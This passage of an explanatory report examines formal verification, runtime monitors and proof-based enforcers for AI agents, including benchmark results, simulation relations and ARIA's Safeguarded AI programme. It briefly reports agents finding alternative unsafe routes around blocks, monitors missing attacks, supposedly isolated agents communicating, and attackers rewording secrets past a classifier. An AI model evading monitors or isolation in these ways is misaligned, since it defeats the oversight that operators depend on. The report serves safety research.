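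Zabolotnii compared the gates with a weighted score on 174 invented cases in which a coding agent proposes a change to a file. With weights and a threshold from a published example, the score let through 56 of the 63 faulty actions that it should have blocked, and all 24 that needed human review. After Zabolotnii tuned the threshold in hindsight, the two methods agreed on every case.

For example, suppose three warning signs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6. No single sign is enough to block an action. If the threshold is 0.2 or less, any sign is enough, which makes the score equivalent to a set of gates. Zabolotnii proves that, if each sign is either present or absent and each appears alone in some case, the score and the gates agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

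Another company's language model then wrote 124 new cases blind. The gates and the tuned score each let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions because no check existed for those faults. A strict rule for combining checks can't make up for a missing one. A proof that the gates always block an action that fails a check would also hold for this system, even though it let 35 faulty actions through.

### The verifier tax

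An agent blocked from taking an unsafe action may still not know how to finish its task safely. Dantas and colleagues report a case in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They call this the *verifier tax* and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes.

The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* by Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026). The title refers to the extra conversation and computing that checks require. The researchers tested two small language models as customer-service agents on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each. The checker was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions. One version used general criteria, and another also had the company's rules. The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly without breaking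 a rule.

| Model and tasks | No checker | General checker | Checker with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without a checker, so blocking can't be the reason it was low. In most rows it rose slightly with a checker. The agents weren't very capable to begin with, completing 5% to 29% of tasks even when runs that broke the rules counted. Checking also required more computing, because the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

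The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Sah and colleagues don't give the counts behind it, and their recovery rate for that model on those tasks is based on only three safety rejections. Their set-up also let an agent's last proposal through after three rejections in a row, the opposite of what a runtime assurance contract requires. This happened in only 28 runs, and ending those runs instead would have changed the outcome of only one task. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from only this study.

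He and colleagues provide a useful comparison, since they tested larger models on a newer version of the same benchmark. These are their results for Claude Opus 4.6, again counting only tasks completed without a violation:

| Method | 50 airline tasks | 114 retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails (a language model judges each action) | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules) | 56.0% | 37.7% |
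| Agent Behavioral Contracts (fixed rules) | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| Soteria (verified plan and monitor) | 88.0% | 90.4% |

The first three monitors made little difference on the airline tasks but reduced safe success on the retail tasks. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, all three raised safe success on the airline tasks from 34% to between 40% and 50%. A verifier tax can therefore occur with capable models, but it isn't inevitable. These results don't show anything like a general limit of 5%.

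### Combining a verified plan with a monitor

Soteria's higher scores come from adding a plan. The language model writes the plan as a diagram of steps and conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks whether every path through it obeys the rules. If the check fails, the model can revise the plan up to eight times. During the task, a monitor checks each tool call before it runs. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan's remaining steps for a permitted alternative.

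Neither verification in advance nor runtime monitoring was enough alone. On the airline tasks, agents with verified plans but no monitor still committed 12 violations using GPT-5.4-mini and 22 using Gemini 3 Flash, because verification sometimes failed and agents didn't always follow their plans. Adding the monitor eliminated these violations and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini.

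If the monitor was built correctly, it had to score zero violations, because it enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count them. The researchers also corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The improvement in task success is more informative, although part of it may come from Soteria's library of verified procedures, such as one for canceling a booking.

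Planning also costs money. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 with no enforcement. On a set of 43 long computer tasks, the same model completed 13 without enforcement but broke rules in 8 of those 13. With Soteria, it completed 8, all without violations.

### Proving that the enforcer works

If a company relies on an enforcer, a fault in the enforcer's code can undo every guarantee. This code is much better suited to proof than a language model is, because it is usually short, its rules are precise, and it doesn't change when the company retrains the model.

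Language models are also making these proofs less work to produce. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form and found bugs in them that people had missed for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that cover 239 of the points where testers feed unusual data into the libraries. The proofs show that the programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, which number more than 10 to the power of 150 million. The proofs don't cover larger inputs, but a runtime enforcer could refuse them.

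The proofs also assume a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. Many office computers and servers use the more complicated x86 design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. The proof is about the compiled machine code, so it holds even if the compiler has a bug.

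A program that never crashes can still make the wrong decision. The office's mail program could run without crashing and still send every forbidden email, so it also needs a proof that it sends nothing without a current approval. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the harder part.

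Kekatos and colleagues repeated their STAC test with VeriMon, a monitor whose core has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It flagged the same 347 attacks as the unverified monitor and missed the same 136. The proof guarantees that VeriMon applies the rules correctly, but the rules didn't cover those attacks.

### Before the act and after it

Basir's claim that later governance can't rule out a reachable violation doesn't apply to enforcement before the act. A block in the mail program changes which transitions can fire, in Basir's terms. It makes the leak unreachable as long as every outgoing message passes through it and nobody can switch it off.

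The objection does apply to an office that reads its agent's log every night and revokes access after a leak. The review can't prevent a leak on the first day, and revoking access doesn't retrieve the file. The review is still worth doing because it can limit a repeating leak to one day instead of a year.

Whether a correction comes in time depends on what the rule forbids. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claim and reverses the decision the next morning. The reversal is too late if the rule forbids any wrongful refusal, but in time if the rule forbids leaving a claimant without money for more than a week. An agency that could prove it always corrects such mistakes within a week would satisfy the second rule on every path. No similar rule would work for a leaked file, because the people who have read it can't be made to forget it.

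## What does a proof about a model say about the deployed system?

Every proof in the previous sections is about a description: a table of the mail program's rules, an equation for a vehicle's position, or a net of places and tokens. The proof applies to the real mail program, vehicle or office only if the description includes everything relevant that the real one can do.

### When a proof carries over

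Engineers state this condition as a *simulation relation*, a pairing of real states with model states. One model state usually stands for many real ones. The pairing must meet three conditions:

1. Every real starting state has a partner among the model's starting states.
2. If s and m are partners and the real system can step from s to s′, then the model can step from m to some partner of s′.
3. A forbidden real state has only forbidden partners.

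Suppose a model checker has shown that the model can't reach a forbidden state. The proof that the real system can't either takes two lines:

- By conditions 1 and 2, every real path has a matching path in the model, with a partner at each step.
- If the real path reached a forbidden state, then by condition 3 the matching path would too, which is impossible.

A single real step without a counterpart can break the first line of the proof.

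*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for systems that involve chance, called a *sound abstraction*. Roughly, suppose an analyst translates both the real system's state before a step and the result of that step into the model's terms. The model must allow the translated result when it starts from the translated state.

Basir connects a Petri net to the world differently, with a map that assigns one real state to each marking. A real state then counts as reachable only if some reachable marking maps to it, so any state the net leaves out is unreachable by definition. The net leaves out almost every real state, because Basir's real states include people's behaviour and the AI model's parameters, which can vary continuously, while markings are lists of whole numbers. Reversing the map would give each real state a marking, but someone would then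 have to check condition 2.

### One missing transition

The agency that scores cases with AI has a net with two permits for cutting reviewers. The proof that one reviewer always remains is correct, because O − K always equals 1. Here R is the agency's reliance on the AI, O is the number of reviewers and K is the number of permits:

```
                    R   O   K
after "codify"      1   3   2
cut                 1   2   1
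cut                 1   1   0
reviewer resigns    1   0   0    forbidden
```

People can resign without a permit, but the net has no transition for a resignation, so condition 2 fails at the last step. Even if a computer checked every line of the proof and found no mistakes, the agency would still end up depending on the AI with nobody left to review it.

A modeler can easily add a transition that removes one token from O, and a model checker then finds the forbidden marking. The agency can't block this step, just as it can't block dismissals by a finance ministry, so it needs a different safeguard, such as software that stops using the AI's scores as soon as the last reviewer leaves.

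Engineers are especially likely to overlook missing transitions between systems they verify separately. Suppose one office agent can read a confidential file but can't send email, and another can send email but can't open the file. Each is safe alone, and the pair is safe if they have no contact. But if both can use the same folder, the first can copy the file there and the second can send it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. An assume-guarantee contract would at least list isolation as an assumption, but someone would still have to test it.

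Engineers can prove some of the links between a model and a system. For instance, they can prove that compiled code does only what the source code permits. But the last link is to a physical object or a group of people, and there condition 2 is an empirical claim. Observing a single step that the model lacks would refute it. A year without observing such a step is evidence for the claim but doesn't prove it.

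### Cameras and text

The lane-keeping controller reads the vehicle's exact position. A real one might have to estimate it from a camera image, and engineers have no equation for the image a given road will produce. They also cannot check every image, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 10 to the power of 4.3 million possible values, hardly any of which look like a road.

Engineers can leave the camera out of the model and include only a limit on its error. If the estimate is wrong by e, the controller corrects a fifth of the wrong distance:

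x′ = x − 0.2(x + e) + w = 0.8x − 0.2e + w

Suppose the camera error e is never more than E in either direction and the wind w stays within 0.1. The smallest set that the vehicle can't leave is |x| ≤ 0.5 + E, so the 1-metre limit holds for any camera error up to half a metre. The proof no longer involves pixels, but it needs evidence that the camera is that accurate.

*Conformal prediction* can supply this kind of evidence without analysing the vision network. An engineer measures the camera's error on 999 images and sorts the errors by size. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th when added to the list, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the 990th-smallest of the original errors. If that 990th error is 0.3 metres, the engineer can use E = 0.3 for the next image with a 99% chance of being right.

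At ten images a second, a one-minute drive produces 600 images, and the error might exceed the bound on about six of them. The engineer can do better by calibrating on whole trips, recording the largest error on each of 99 trips and using the 95th-smallest of these as E. The error then has at least a 95% chance of staying within E for the whole of the next trip.

This guarantee assumes that the next trip takes place under the same mix of conditions as the trips in the calibration data. Unexpected snow would violate that assumption, and a new controller might too. If the new controller lets the vehicle drift closer to the edge of the lane, the camera will produce views that were rare in the calibration data.

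Text is harder because its errors can't be limited to a small amount, such as half a metre. A program that labels emails as confidential or harmless is either right or wrong, and a single miss can be a leak. The office can use 999 confidential emails to set the program's threshold so that it has at most a 1% chance of missing the next one. But like the bounds from sampled conversations, the 1% limit doesn't hold against an attacker, who might keep rewording a secret until the program lets it through.

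Learned *world models*, which predict the consequences of an AI system's actions, have similar problems. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction does not establish safety, partly because errors can persist when the model is updated. Average accuracy in particular can be misleading, since a model with an average error of one centimetre might be exact on 99 steps and a metre off on the hundredth.

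*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that a verifier can analyse, and points to recent work on learning models with measurable error. If engineers can establish a maximum error, they can treat it as extra wind. With perfect perception, the lane example is safe for wind of up to 0.2 metres per step. The wind in the example is at most 0.1 metres per step, so the model can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres at each step and the proof still holds.

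### Counting reviewers and reliance

The traffic and risk-scoring nets have places for institutional reliance and the capacity to intervene. Someone has to measure both quantities before anyone can put tokens in those places.

The agency's payroll can overstate the number of working reviewers, because it includes reviewers on long-term sick leave. If the count may be one too high, the agency can require at least two reviewers on the payroll. In the net, this means starting with one permit instead of two, so that O − K always equals 2. The agency can then cut only one post.

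Reliance is harder to measure, because an officer who accepts a recommendation may have checked it and agreed. An outside inspectorate could insert fictitious cases with wrong recommendations and count how many the officers accept. With 200 cases, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points. The agency shouldn't run this test, since it has an interest in the result and could warn its officers.

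Measurement errors can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose auditors examine thousands of decisions and report that a person had a real chance to review 83% of them. Basir's illustrative threshold is 80%, so the agency appears to pass. But suppose the auditors recognise only 95% of the real chances, and wrongly credit a share f of the decisions that nobody had a real chance to review. The true share p then satisfies

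0.83 = 0.95p + f(1 − p)

| Share wrongly credited, f | True share, p |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 84.0% |
| 35% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 73.3% |

This is a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how far an assumption can change before the conclusion changes. The agency passes only if f is at most 35%. To estimate f, a second team could observe the officers making a few hundred decisions and compare its notes with the audit. This is a form of *calibration*, which means checking a measurement against a more reliable one.

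The estimate may not stay valid for long. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the agency's budget depends on its score, managers may offer reviews too rushed to be useful, which would increase f.

The model also needs the right transitions, and auditing its numbers can't show whether it has them. Staff often know about workarounds that the written procedures leave out. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Interviews are a sensible way to look for missing transitions, but they can't show that none remain.

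*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a model for controlling AI must cover people's social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. People also respond to the system, which makes them harder to model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that people near a robot change their behaviour according to the path it takes. Officers may likewise change how carefully they check the AI's scores after its first publicised mistake, so earlier measurements may no longer apply.

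### When the system learns

Retraining can make a proof obsolete, because the proof may depend on weights that are no longer in use. An analyst can treat the weights as part of the system's rules or as part of its state. Basir does both, counting the weights as state but also treating retraining as an act of governance that changes the system's structure.

If the weights are part of the rules, every update requires a new check. If they are part of the state, one proof has to cover every value they might take. The lane controller is simple enough for such a proof. Its correction is

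u = −p·max(0, x) + q·max(0, −x)

where p and q are both 0.2. Suppose retraining may change each of them to anything between 0.1 and 1.9. To the right of the centre, the next position is (1 − p)x + w, and to the left it is (1 − q)x + w. Both 1 − p and 1 − q lie between −0.9 and 0.9. A vehicle within 1 metre of the centre is therefore still within 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 metre after the next step. The weights could even change at every step without affecting the proof, provided that the training software rejects any update outside the range.

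This method soon gives very loose bounds as networks get larger. If a neuron adds 1,000 inputs of size 1 and each weight may change by 0.01, the sum may change by as much as 10. Retraining can also alter every weight.

The alternative is to verify the new network but reuse as much of the old proof as possible. The control envelope that Teuber and colleagues used for collision avoidance allows this. If the network changes, the proof about the aircraft's motion still holds, and only the check of the network's outputs has to run again. Likewise, the proof about the office's mail program still holds however the agent is retrained.

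An update can also arrive while the system is running. Suppose engineers have proved that the new network is safe for any vehicle that starts within 0.5 metres of the centre, but the update arrives when the vehicle is 0.8 metres away. Both networks have valid proofs, but neither covers the rest of this trip. For the new proof to apply, the software would have to delay the update until the vehicle is back within 0.5 metres of the centre.

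### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed making proofs about models the basis of AI safety. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which provides evidence that anyone can check that the AI meets the specification within the model.

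Some advocates of formal verification argue that testing alone can't provide strong enough assurance for very capable AI systems, and they compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for using models but a weaker one for proofs, because engineers estimate the loads on a bridge and add a margin rather than prove that it will stand.

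The proposal allows for uncertainty about the model. Suppose the model has at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification within it. Then the probability that the AI meets the specification in the real world for n steps is at least 0.9999ⁿ. This lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Someone also has to justify the 0.01% figure, which may be as hard as building the model.

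In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The Perseverance rover's landing software had a formal guarantee against failures caused by its own bugs, but this didn't cover the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for about a fifth of that risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

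Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the data that detailed models need. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Predicting how a person will react to a chatbot's answer might require a model of the whole brain.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because its designers still have to show that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they analysed specific threats directly.

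*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, replies that a model can be correct without being precise. For example, a model might include only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Similarly, the lane proof needs a limit on the wind but no weather forecast.

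Dickson also says the proposal promises a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, answers that the specification can include probabilities of harm. The 2024 paper supports this answer, since its definition explicitly allows an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The main disagreement is therefore whether a model can include everything that might happen and still be narrow enough to prove something useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by *nondeterminism*, which means listing possible behaviours and verifying the system for all of them. A reader of the reply asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. Allowing every possible reaction would bring back the constant false alarms about misled customers.

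The answer differs between domains. In the reply, the co-author accepts that the approach is not promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual people's choices unless these average out, and recommends electricity grids and supply chains instead. Suppose a million homes each draw 2 kilowatts half the time and nothing otherwise. If the model allows any combination, total demand could be anywhere from 0 to 2,000 megawatts. If the homes behave independently, the chance that demand falls outside 995 to 1,005 megawatts at any given moment is less than one in a million. But many people may switch on a kettle at half-time in a football match, and a model that assumes independence would then give a range that is narrow but wrong.

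The reply also recommends a monitor that checks the model against observations, with a safer controller to fall back on, as in the Simplex design. The guarantee applies only while the system behaves as the model allows, and the monitor tests whether it does. This answers another reader's objection that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The monitor's main weakness is that the first unexpected step may already be the harmful one.

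Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof about a model leaves us to check whether the model matches the system, but that may be easier than the original problem. Checking that a five-state table describes the office's mail program is much easier than predicting everything its language model might write. For the benefits agency, checking that a model describes the agency may be no easier than judging the agency directly.

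### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction to put these ideas into practice. Its goals were to show that advanced AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

ARIA has since cancelled the programme's planned machine-learning phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems.

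Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's immediate focus is cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. The projects aim to provide proofs for production software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices.

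Ammann also lists an unsolved problem that Dickson had raised, which is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the deployed system. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a program or a set of weights is the one in the proof, but showing that the hardware runs it correctly requires separate evidence.

ARIA says it changed direction because AI was progressing quickly, not because modelling had failed. Even so, the programme now concentrates on software, where the link between a model and the real system is easiest to establish. Existing projects on physical systems will continue to their planned end, and Ammann hopes to return to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, possibly before anyone has tested the approach on the kind of large physical system that Dickson considers too complex to model.
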